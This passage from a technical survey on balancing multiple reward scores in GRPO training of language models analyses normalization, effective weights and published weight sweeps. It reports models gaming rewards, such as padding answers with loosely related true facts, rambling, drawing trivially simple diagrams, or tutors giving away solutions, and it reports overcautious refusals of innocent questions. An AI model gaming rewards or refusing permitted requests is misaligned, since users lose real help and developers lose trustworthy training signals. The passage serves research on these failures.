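If only one of 16 answers fails, it gets an advantage of about −3.9 (−3.75 with the standard deviation Liu and colleagues use), nearly four times as large as a failing answer gets when half of them fail. This is useful if the failure is real, but if the judge made a mistake, training pushes hard against a good answer. If all 16 pass, the question has no effect on the update, whatever its weight.

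As the policy improves, more groups fall into the last row. If each answer passes with 99% probability, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain a failure. Zheng and colleagues measure a score's total signal as the sum of its squared advantages over a batch. They show that after separate normalization, this sum is proportional to the share of groups in which the score varies. At step 40 of their mathematics runs, the length score supplied 31–46% as much signal as the correctness score, despite equal weights. Late in training, when nearly every answer was short enough, it supplied less than 4% as much.

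The correction multiplies each score by a factor that grows as fewer groups vary, up to a limit of 5. Two versions of it brought a 4-billion-parameter model to 99% length compliance in 59 and 66 steps, while GDPO took 111.

Even when each score is normalized separately, changing its weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight on a length score barely changed how many answers were too long.

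### Fixed reference statistics

A third option is to normalize the scores before training starts and keep the scale fixed. In Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, the researchers sampled answers from the starting model of a medical question-answering system and calculated the mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ of each score. Throughout training, they replaced every score rᵢ by

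(rᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

and cut the result off at −5 and 5. They then weighted and added these scores and applied GRPO to the sum.

This puts a yes-or-no verdict and an open-ended reward-model score on a similar scale, and the exchange rate between them no longer changes with every group. If half of the starting model's answers passed a question, sᵢ is 0.5. When 15 of 16 answers pass later in training, the one failure lies 1.9 below the group's average on the rescaled score, rather than 3.9. (GRPO's own division comes after that.)

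The cutoff can weaken the penalty for rare but serious failures. Suppose the starting model breaks a safety rule in 1% of its answers. A violation would get a rescaled score of about −10, which the cutoff raises to −5. That roughly halves the difference in score between breaking the rule and keeping it, and the designer would need to raise the weight to compensate.

Ichihara and colleagues compared fixed statistics with MO-GRPO on their translation task. Neither method led the model to exploit readability, and MO-GRPO did slightly better. This suggests that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. But Ichihara and colleagues warn that one set of statistics may not suit all texts. The Llama model's translations, for instance, had an average readability of 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media posts. Fixed statistics also don't prevent a weight from canceling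 when only one score varies, because GRPO still divides by the spread of the sum.

### What to record during training

Xu and colleagues first tried to balance their scores automatically. They calculated each score's share of the average total reward and adjusted the weights to keep the shares equal, but the weights oscillated. When the model learned formatting quickly, the scheme cut the weight on formatting, the model's formatting got worse, and the scheme raised the weight again. They attribute the oscillation to the scheme not accounting for how hard each objective was to learn.

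An evaluator's share of the reward is the wrong measure of its effect on the update. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so an evaluator that gives every answer 0.9 has no effect on the update, even if that score makes up most of the reward.

The better quantity to log is the effective weight, the number in front of the standardized score in the advantage. Its formula depends on the method:

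| Method | Effective weight of score i | Value of one point of score i |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the weighted sum | wᵢσᵢ / σ_R | wᵢ / σ_R |
| GRPO without dividing by σ_R | wᵢσᵢ | wᵢ |
| Separate normalization | wᵢ, or 0 if the score doesn't vary | wᵢ / σᵢ |
| Fixed statistics, then GRPO | wᵢσᵢ / (sᵢσ_R) | wᵢ / (sᵢσ_R) |

In the last row, σ_R is the spread of the sum of the rescaled scores.

A designer should average the effective weight over all the groups in a batch, counting it as zero for groups where the score doesn't vary. Leaving those groups out would hide the decline that Zheng and colleagues measured. The designer also has to log the average throughout training, because the spreads change as the policy learns.

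The correlation between each score and the final advantage is also worth logging because, unlike the effective weight, it reflects the influence of the other scores. If a score has a sizable effective weight but a correlation near zero, the other scores are canceling its influence, and the problem is a conflict between objectives rather than a difference in scale.

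## Which qualities conflict: helpfulness, correctness, length and safety

Weights matter little for two qualities that rise and fall together, so a developer first needs to know which qualities conflict.

A fall in one measured quality as another rises has three possible causes. The task may not allow an answer that is good on both. Such answers may exist, but the model can't produce them or the training method fails to teach them. Or the evaluator may wrongly mark them down. A developer has to choose a balance only in the first case. In the other two, a better model, training method or evaluator could improve both qualities.

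### Two measurements before training

Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether a developer can predict conflicts before training. They paired helpfulness with seven other qualities from two public datasets. In HelpSteer, people scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness.

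The researchers took two measurements for each pair of qualities. The first was the conflict rate in the dataset, excluding ties. The second was the correlation between the two qualities' scores on a reference model's answers. To make the reference model, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers that had scored well for helpfulness. It then answered 400 new prompts, and ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 separate scores, graded each answer on both qualities.

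They then trained five or six models for each pair of qualities, with weights on helpfulness between 0.1 and 0.9. Their method, MODPO, trains on existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of sampling and scoring new ones. The results are therefore better evidence of which qualities conflict than of how GRPO would handle those conflicts. They trained each model only once, and ArmoRM was the only evaluator.

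| Quality paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 0.20 | Two of five |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 0.23 | Only 0.9 |
| Concision (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
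| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

Concision is the verbosity score with its sign reversed, which is why the two conflict rates add up to one.

On HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the results well. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on correctness, helpfulness rose from 0.62 to 0.70 and correctness from 0.64 to 0.71. Concision, by contrast, traded off against helpfulness. At a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.57 for helpfulness, while at 0.8 they averaged 217 words and scored 0.70. At a weight of 0.4, however, answers were about as helpful as the reference model's and averaged 84 words instead of 202.

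There was almost no trade-off between helpfulness and correctness for the weight to control. Helpfulness was highest, at 0.70, when its weight was lowest, and fell to 0.67 as the weight rose to 0.8. When the researchers had the same models answer again with limits on repetition, helpfulness stayed between 0.67 and 0.68 at every weight.

The correlation of 0.98 probably overstates how closely the two qualities are related. HelpSteer's human scores for them correlate at 0.85, though on different answers, and ArmoRM's scores may include some of the spillover found in other judges' scores.

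### Where the prediction failed

For UltraFeedback, the second quality got worse at every weight, although the high correlations and low conflict rates had suggested that both qualities would improve together. Helpfulness also got worse in 13 of the 15 models, so this wasn't a trade-off. The models had started to ramble. Their answers averaged 600 to 970 words, compared with 234 for the reference model, and about nine in ten or more contained a repeated four-token sequence (a token is a word or part of one).

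Tsoi and Dönmez then had the same models, including the reference model, answer again with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence. The trained models' answers became less than half as long. Their helpfulness scores rose to between 0.54 and 0.56, well above the reference model's 0.44. The table shows the scores for the other quality in each pair:

| | Reference model, first answers | Trained models, first answers | Reference model, second answers | Trained models, second answers |
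|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.532 | 0.392–0.424 | 0.535 | 0.548–0.553 |
| Instruction-following | 0.515 | 0.395–0.437 | 0.504 | 0.536–0.549 |
| Truthfulness | 0.602 | 0.419–0.507 | 0.595 | 0.543–0.574 |

Honesty and instruction-following now improved along with helpfulness at every weight, as predicted. The same test barely changed the HelpSteer scores.

The test can't show why the scores rose, because the answers changed in length, wording and content as well as repetition, and ArmoRM graded both versions. The answers may have become better, or they may only have lost a feature that lowers ArmoRM's scores. Some of the improvement is probably real, since most readers would dislike an answer that repeats itself for 900 words, but confirming this would require a different evaluator.

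Truthfulness still fell while helpfulness rose, so the two may really conflict. The trained models' answers were still two to three times as long as the reference model's, which gave them more room for false statements.

The correlation measurement also has a weakness that could explain part of the failed prediction. The reference model wrote only one answer per prompt, so the two scores may correlate because some prompts are easier than others, and such a correlation doesn't affect training. The conflict rate avoids this problem, but for UltraFeedback it relies on GPT-4's scores, which the researchers say track length more closely than HelpSteer's human scores do.

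### Correct answers and admitted ignorance

The HelpSteer result still leaves room for conflicts involving correctness. Correctness can mean giving the right answer or avoiding false statements, and these two goals conflict whenever a model is unsure.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO to train models to answer factual questions. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1, and the researchers varied the reward a for admitting ignorance. If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

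p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

Guessing therefore pays when 2p − 1 is greater than a, or when p is greater than (1 + a)/2. The table compares this threshold with the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a question-answering test, with retrieved documents to consult:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
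| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the only evaluator question is "Is this answer correct?", admitting ignorance gets a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer. The model then almost never admits ignorance.

This reward works well as a control. Each increase produced fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones, in line with the formula, but the tradeoff varied a lot. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 20.1 percentage points and correct ones by 3.7 points. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only another 3.6 points and correct ones by another 6.1 points.

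The conflict comes from the limits of the model's knowledge, since a model that knew every answer would never need to guess or abstain. It also appears only when the trained models are compared with each other, because all four gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the model before training. Without retrieved documents, there was less room for improvement. Averaged over four tests, a reward of 0 for abstaining cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, but correct answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. A reward of −1 raised correct answers to 36.7% and wrong answers to 63.3%.

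### Facts, detail and relevance

In longer answers, a model can avoid errors by saying less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore rewarded detail and relevance as well as accuracy. Their system splits an answer into factual claims and checks each one against web search results. If F of the T claims have support, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer beats the starting model's, otherwise 0)

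The first term measures precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second, with weight λ, rewards detail. The third, with weight μ, uses an LLM judge to compare the answer's overall quality and relevance with those of an answer from the starting model.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's spread, and GPT-4o judged the final win rates:

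| Weight on detail (λ) | Weight on relevance (μ) | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, precision and detail hardly conflicted. With the weight on relevance at 0.1, raising the weight on detail from 0.01 to 0.1 produced 35% more supported claims with no loss of precision, but the win rate fell by 6 points. The models had learned to add true statements that were easy to make but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

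The size of the terms helps explain this. At a weight of 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, while winning the relevance comparison adds 0.1. At a weight of 0.01, doubling the claims adds only 0.007, so padding an answer with loosely related facts is rarely worth losing the comparison.

Even the model trained only on precision became more detailed. The likely reason is that the "+ 1" in the formula, which Chen and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero, also rewards detail. An answer that makes one claim, which is true, scores 0.5, while an answer that makes 50 claims, all true, scores 0.98.

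The expected conflict between precision and detail did appear with a different training method. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers, precision rose by 10.9 points but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. No human annotators checked the results, which rest on the automatic claim checker and GPT-4o.

### Warmth and accuracy

A quality that seems to concern only style can also conflict with correctness. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had a language model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewrites. The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average across tests of medical knowledge, trivia, common misconceptions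 and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

Several checks point to warmth as the cause:

- The warm models wrote shorter answers, but correcting for length only lowered the gap to 7.0 points.
- Two models that the researchers fine-tuned on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors.
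- The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics (except Llama 8B on general knowledge), and they refused harmful requests about as often.

Asking two of the models to be warm in the prompt, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

However, the result depends on how the researchers defined warmth. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reprints their rewriting instructions in its appendix. The instructions were to preserve every fact, but also to offer "sincere reassurance" and validate the user's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may also validate false beliefs. If so, some of the conflict comes from this definition of warmth, and training on friendliness without validation might reduce accuracy less.

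*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) raises the related objection that the real question is when warmth is appropriate. Its experiments separate the effect of warmth from the effect of training on unfamiliar data, and include a dataset in which the tone, such as direct, professional or warm, depends on the subject. Ibrahim and colleagues have also softened their claim. In the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, they write that warmth training "can" undermine performance.

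The study shows that a developer who adds a weight on warmth should test accuracy on emotional messages and false beliefs, because standard benchmarks missed most of the drop in accuracy. It didn't measure how much a given weight would reduce accuracy, because none of the five models was trained with a weighted reward.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is the best documented, and all three causes contribute to it. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on one did worse than chance on the other. They also tested whether adding summarization data caused the same problem. It didn't reduce accuracy on either task, and they concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was "relatively unique".

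The conflict is still large. Lee and colleagues scored a starting model's answers with a separate reward model for each quality, using prompts from Bai and colleagues' data and from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. The conflict rate was 74% on both datasets, compared with 62–64% for humor and helpfulness. The rate for the overall quality of summaries and their faithfulness to the source was 56%, close to the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated.

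*GD²PO* (2026) reports that conflicts between rewards for helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training, whereas conflicts between rewards for tool calling faded quickly in some models and lasted longer or peaked later in others.

Some of this conflict is in the task. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives two examples with scores from reward models:

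| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
| | Refuses | −0.46 | 15.13 |
| Help with a phishing website | Refuses, but offers legitimate guidance | 11.81 | 12.31 |
| | Refuses and warns of legal consequences | −5.06 | 18.50 |

No answer can both reveal the address and protect the senator's privacy. The conflict is much milder in the phishing example, because offering a legitimate alternative gains far more helpfulness than it loses in harmlessness. If the weights add up to one, a weighted sum can handle both cases when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.27 and 0.82. Above 0.82, giving the address earns a higher reward than withholding it, and below 0.27, a bare refusal of the phishing request earns a higher reward than offering the alternative.

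Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, sampled many answers per prompt and concluded that the prompt itself limits which combinations of scores a model can reach. If so, the severity of the conflict would depend on the mix of prompts. A developer who trains mostly on dangerous requests would see a much harsher trade-off than one who trains on everyday questions.

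Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more in smaller models. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on both qualities and raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. Greater size may not remove the conflict entirely, since *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both qualities still don't consistently match models trained on one.

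The training method also affects whether a model can improve on two conflicting qualities at once. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes a test on examples where helpfulness and honesty favored different answers. Training one model directly on both sets of preferences lowered helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. From the same starting scores, MODPO, which weights the two objectives explicitly, raised helpfulness to 0.61 and honesty to 0.34.

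The remaining cause of conflict is the evaluator. Lee and colleagues noticed that models set to favor harmlessness refused innocent questions, including "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but another that wasn't used in training penalized them. As the weight on harmlessness increased, reward models not used in training eventually gave the answers lower scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The apparent trade-off was partly a fault in the training score. The problem didn't arise on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually the right response.

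Faults like this can start in the data. Bai and colleagues asked contractors to pick the more harmful of two answers, so their data showed what to avoid but not how to respond well to a dangerous request. They would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, instead of flatly refusing. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator".

To find the cause of a particular trade-off, a developer could take some prompts on which the scores conflict and have a skilled person write the best answer they can to each. If the evaluator scores these answers highly on both qualities, the trade-off comes from the model or its training. If one score is low, reading the answer should show whether it lacks that quality or the evaluator has misjudged it.

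## What happened when the weights were changed

The most direct way to test the effect of the weights is to train the same model several times, changing only the weights. Helpfulness and harmlessness are a good pair to start with because they conflict enough for the weights to affect the result.

### A weight that worked

Tsoi and Dönmez trained eleven versions of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The weight on helpfulness ran from 0 to 1, and harmlessness got the rest. As in their other experiments, they used existing pairs of answers instead of sampling new ones. One reward model then scored the new models' answers for helpfulness and another scored them for harm:

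| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 13.2 |

Raising the weight by 0.2 or more always made the answers both more helpful and more harmful. With steps of 0.1, 3 of the 20 changes went in the opposite direction. Tsoi and Dönmez trained only one model per weight, so these reversals may be due to chance, but a developer who trains only one model faces the same uncertainty.

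Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.6 reduced helpfulness by 4.0 points and harm by 3.3 points. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0 reduced helpfulness by another 6.7 points and harm by another 12.2. A developer who started from the most helpful model and lowered the weight would therefore at first lose more helpfulness for each point of harm removed than they would later.

The researchers report only these two scores for the eleven models, so the sweep gives no evidence about side effects. The scoring models were also trained on the same family of data as the training pairs, so a different evaluator might find a weaker effect. Tsoi and Dönmez say that changing the weight does steer the model but doesn't guarantee a particular result.

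### More weight on syntax, worse syntax

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, got a much worse result. They trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

- Syntax is how well the diagram follows 16 rules of the notation, for example that every split in the process has a matching join.
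- Readability (their term is "pragmatic quality") combines 15 measures of complexity, and simpler diagrams score higher.
- Faithfulness ("semantic quality") is the similarity to a reference diagram on seven measures.

An output that the program couldn't turn into a valid diagram got a reward of −1. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) on example diagrams. They then applied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts the probability of a whole answer at once. They compared equal weights with three settings that put 0.6 on one quality and 0.2 on each of the others, and tested every model on 105 descriptions. The scores are averages over valid diagrams only:

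| Model and weights | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, syntax 0.6 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama, readability 0.6 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama, faithfulness 0.6 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
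| Qwen, equal | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen, syntax 0.6 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen, readability 0.6 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen, faithfulness 0.6 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

For Llama, each of the three qualities scored lower when it had 60% of the weight than when it had a third. Raising the weight on syntax from a third to 60%, three times the weight of each other quality, cut the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662, and the model produced 20 fewer valid diagrams.

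Giving a criterion extra weight improved Qwen's score on that criterion in one case out of three. Extra weight on readability raised readability by 0.023 and also improved faithfulness, but syntax fell by 0.076. Extra weight on syntax had no significant effect on syntax, and extra weight on faithfulness lowered faithfulness.

### Why the syntax weight failed

A different balance between the qualities can't explain Llama's result, because the equal-weight model was better on all three. It would even have earned more of the syntax-weighted reward. Its valid diagrams average

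0.6 · 0.926 + 0.2 · 0.934 + 0.2 · 0.594 = 0.86

on that reward, while those of the model trained on it average 0.68. If invalid outputs count as −1, the gap grows to 0.81 against 0.32. Training therefore missed a much better policy that the same network could represent.

The KL penalty is unlikely to have kept the syntax-weighted run from reaching the equal-weight run's better policy. Rombach and colleagues left the penalty at their training software's default and don't state its strength. But the equal-weight run reached that policy despite the penalty, and moving to it gains even more reward under the syntax weights than under equal weights.

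One of the two explanations Rombach and colleagues offer is that the 3:1:1 weighting made the update depend on differences in syntax alone, and the sampled diagrams may have differed too little in syntax to give a clear signal. However, a score's effective weight is its weight times its spread. If syntax barely varied, the readability and faithfulness scores would have driven the update and neither should have fallen, but both did.

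Their other explanation is that the three qualities depend on the same structure, so optimizing for one disrupts the others. This could explain the losses in readability and faithfulness, but not the loss in syntax itself.

Chance is a serious alternative explanation for the differences between settings, because the researchers trained only one model per setting. The exception was equal weights, which they ran twice, using two separately written programs that compute the same reward. Llama's syntax score was 0.926 in one run and 0.869 in the other. When they skipped the fine-tuning on example diagrams, the two equal-weight runs scored 0.664 and 0.839. The paper's significance tests don't account for this variation between training runs, because they measure only variation between test cases.

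The equal-weight run at 0.664 scored 0.885 for readability and 0.546 for faithfulness, almost the same as the syntax-weighted run's 0.884 and 0.551. The two models may have learned to produce the same kind of poor diagram. Rombach and colleagues notice the match in syntax and suspect a shared cause, but they don't conclude that the weighting may have been incidental.

The reward for validity may be part of that cause. Only 34% of the fine-tuned Llama's test outputs were valid. If sampled outputs were valid at the same rate, about 80% of groups of four would contain both valid and invalid diagrams. A valid diagram earns about 1.7 points more than an invalid one, far more than the usual difference between two valid diagrams. Early training would then mostly reinforce whatever kind of diagram was reliably valid, regardless of which quality had the most weight. Repeating the training at each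 setting with several random seeds would show whether extra weight on syntax makes the bad outcome more likely.

### Whether equal weights are a good default

Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is strong evidence for another setting. But without the fine-tuning on example diagrams, their Llama run with a weight of 0.6 on faithfulness beat one of the two equal-weight runs on all three qualities, scoring 0.867 against 0.664 on syntax.

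Two medical studies also got worse results with equal weights than with the weights they had chosen. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes case reports on rare diseases and is trained on six scores, all computed by code. The researchers repeated GRPO from the same starting model with three other sets of weights, including an equal one, and the original weights gave the highest average result.

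In *CAREAgent* (2026), a model that writes clinical orders trained on scores for format, reasoning and the final answer. The table gives the accuracy of its orders (F1, which penalizes both missing and unnecessary items) on three test sets:

| Weights (format : reasoning : answer) | MedChain | Private data | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 : 6 | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 30.36 | 22.74 | 27.86 |
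| 1 : 6 : 3 | 29.57 | 22.93 | 27.69 |

The answers were best when their score had the largest share of the total weight, as they should be if the weight works. Doubling that share from 30% to 60% improved the results by between 0.8 and 4.2 points, but the effect was small on two of the three test sets.

Increasing a term's weight doesn't always increase its effect. *ProSR* (2026) reports results from varying the weights of two additional reward terms for a model that reasons about space in images. The researchers set each weight to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 while holding the other constant. For both terms, the middle value gave the best average accuracy and the best result on all three diagnostics of the reasoning. Accuracy varied by less than a point, and the researchers call their method stable over this range.

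Papers usually report sweeps like these to justify their chosen weights, so the sweeps are weak evidence of how far the weights control the result. *ProSR* used the best-scoring values in its main experiments. With differences this small, chance likely explains some of those values' lead.

### An objective that the model meets at any weight

Readability rose in all three of Qwen's weighted runs, including the two in which the extra weight was on another criterion. Rombach and colleagues think this happened because readability is the easiest of the three criteria to improve, since a model can always draw a simpler diagram. When they raised the reward for invalid outputs from −1 to 0, Qwen drew nearly the same simple structure for every description. Readability reached 0.964 and syntax fell to 0.750.

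Liu and colleagues studied such differences in difficulty directly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems with two yes-or-no scores, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The weight on correctness stayed at 1 while they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.25. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, for GRPO and for GDPO, their method that normalizes each score separately:

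| Weight on length | GRPO: too long | GRPO: correct | GDPO: too long | GDPO: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 0.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 3.9% | 54.7% |

The share of overlong answers rose clearly only when the weight reached 0.25, and even then at least 95% of answers stayed within the length limit. Under GRPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points as the weight fell over the whole range, but it stayed below its level before training.

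According to Liu and colleagues, this happens because writing less is much easier than solving more problems, so the model learns to do that first whatever the weights. When they trained a smaller model with equal weights, its length score was nearly perfect within about 100 of 500 steps, while its correctness score dropped. A lower weight on length may slow this down, but 500 steps were apparently enough for the model to learn to write short answers at every weight they tried. Once nearly all the answers in a group are short enough, the length score stops varying and no longer affects the update.

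The size of the weights also matters. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p if it keeps its answer short and with a higher probability q if it writes more. A short answer earns p + w on average, where w is the weight on length, and a long answer earns q. Writing more pays only if

q − p > w

At a weight of 1, extra length never increases the total reward. At 0.5, it does so only on problems where it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and there are probably few of those. Most of the useful range for this weight may therefore lie below 0.25, where Liu and colleagues didn't test.

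### Counting the length score only for correct answers

Their remedy is a conditioned reward, which counts the easier score only when the harder one reaches a chosen threshold. Here, an answer earns the length score only if it is also correct. A short wrong answer then earns nothing, so the model can't collect the easy reward by giving up on the problem. The same sweep gave very different results on AIME:

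| Weight on conditioned length | GRPO: too long | GRPO: correct | GDPO: too long | GDPO: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 53.3% | 12.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.75 | 38.3% | 55.5% | 31.9% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 56.5% | 32.1% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 51.2% | 56.8% | 32.8% | 57.7% |

With the conditioned reward, each reduction in the weight produced more overlong answers. Under GRPO, the increases were fairly even, between 5.5 and 9.1 points per step, and accuracy rose as well. Under GDPO, nearly all of the increase came when the weight was lowered from 1 to 0.75, and accuracy showed no trend. Liu and colleagues say that models trained with the conditioned reward "behave more predictably". On AIME, the direction of the effect was predictable under both methods, but its size was predictable only under GRPO.

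The earlier calculation suggests why the weight became more useful. A short answer now earns p(1 + w) on average, so writing more pays if

(q − p) / p > w

Dividing by p makes a big difference on hard problems. If a short answer succeeds 20% of the time and a long one 32%, the plain reward favors the long answer only at weights below 0.12. With the conditioned reward, the switch comes at 0.6, in the middle of the range that Liu and colleagues tested. On an easy problem, with success rates of 90% and 94%, the switch stays near 0.04 either way. This fits their results on MATH, an easier test on which the model was already 93.6% correct. There, no more than 6.4% of answers were too long at any weight, even with the conditioned reward. (The calculation leaves out GRPO's rescaling and the order in which the model learns things.)

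Besides changing the priority of length, conditioning increases the incentive to be correct. With a weight of 1, a short correct answer earns 2 points more than a short wrong one, compared with 1 point more under the plain reward. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from this difference, which a developer could also create by raising the weight on correctness. The conditioned reward also doesn't discourage long wrong answers. The model was wrong on more than 40% of its AIME attempts, and the reported shares of overlong answers don't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

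The same researchers also tested adding a new score to the reward. They trained the model to write code using the share of tests passed and a conditioned length score, then repeated the training with a third score for code that runs without errors. Under GRPO, the share of programs with errors fell on all four test sets, for example from 14.1% to 3.9% on CodeContests. The share of tests passed changed by less than 2.5 percentage points on each set, but the share of overlong answers rose on three of the four, including from 5.2% to 11.2% on Apps.

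### Weights on an LLM judge's verdict

Programs supplied the scores for the diagrams, the mathematics and the code. Published sweeps of the weight on an LLM judge's score are rare. The most detailed is by Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model as a mathematics tutor for a simulated student, which was another language model. The reward for a conversation is

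R = s − λ · (1 if the judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

where s is the share of the student's final attempts that are correct. The judge answers two questions, one about whether the tutor gave away the solution and one about whether the tutor was helpful. It answers each question twice, and a single rejection is enough to trigger the penalty. The weight on the verdict is λ.

The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family checked whether the tutor had given away the solution, and a reward model that played no part in training scored the teaching:

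| Weight on the verdict (λ) | Gave away the solution | Rise in student's success (points) | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 18.4% | 24.7 | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 | 4.4 |

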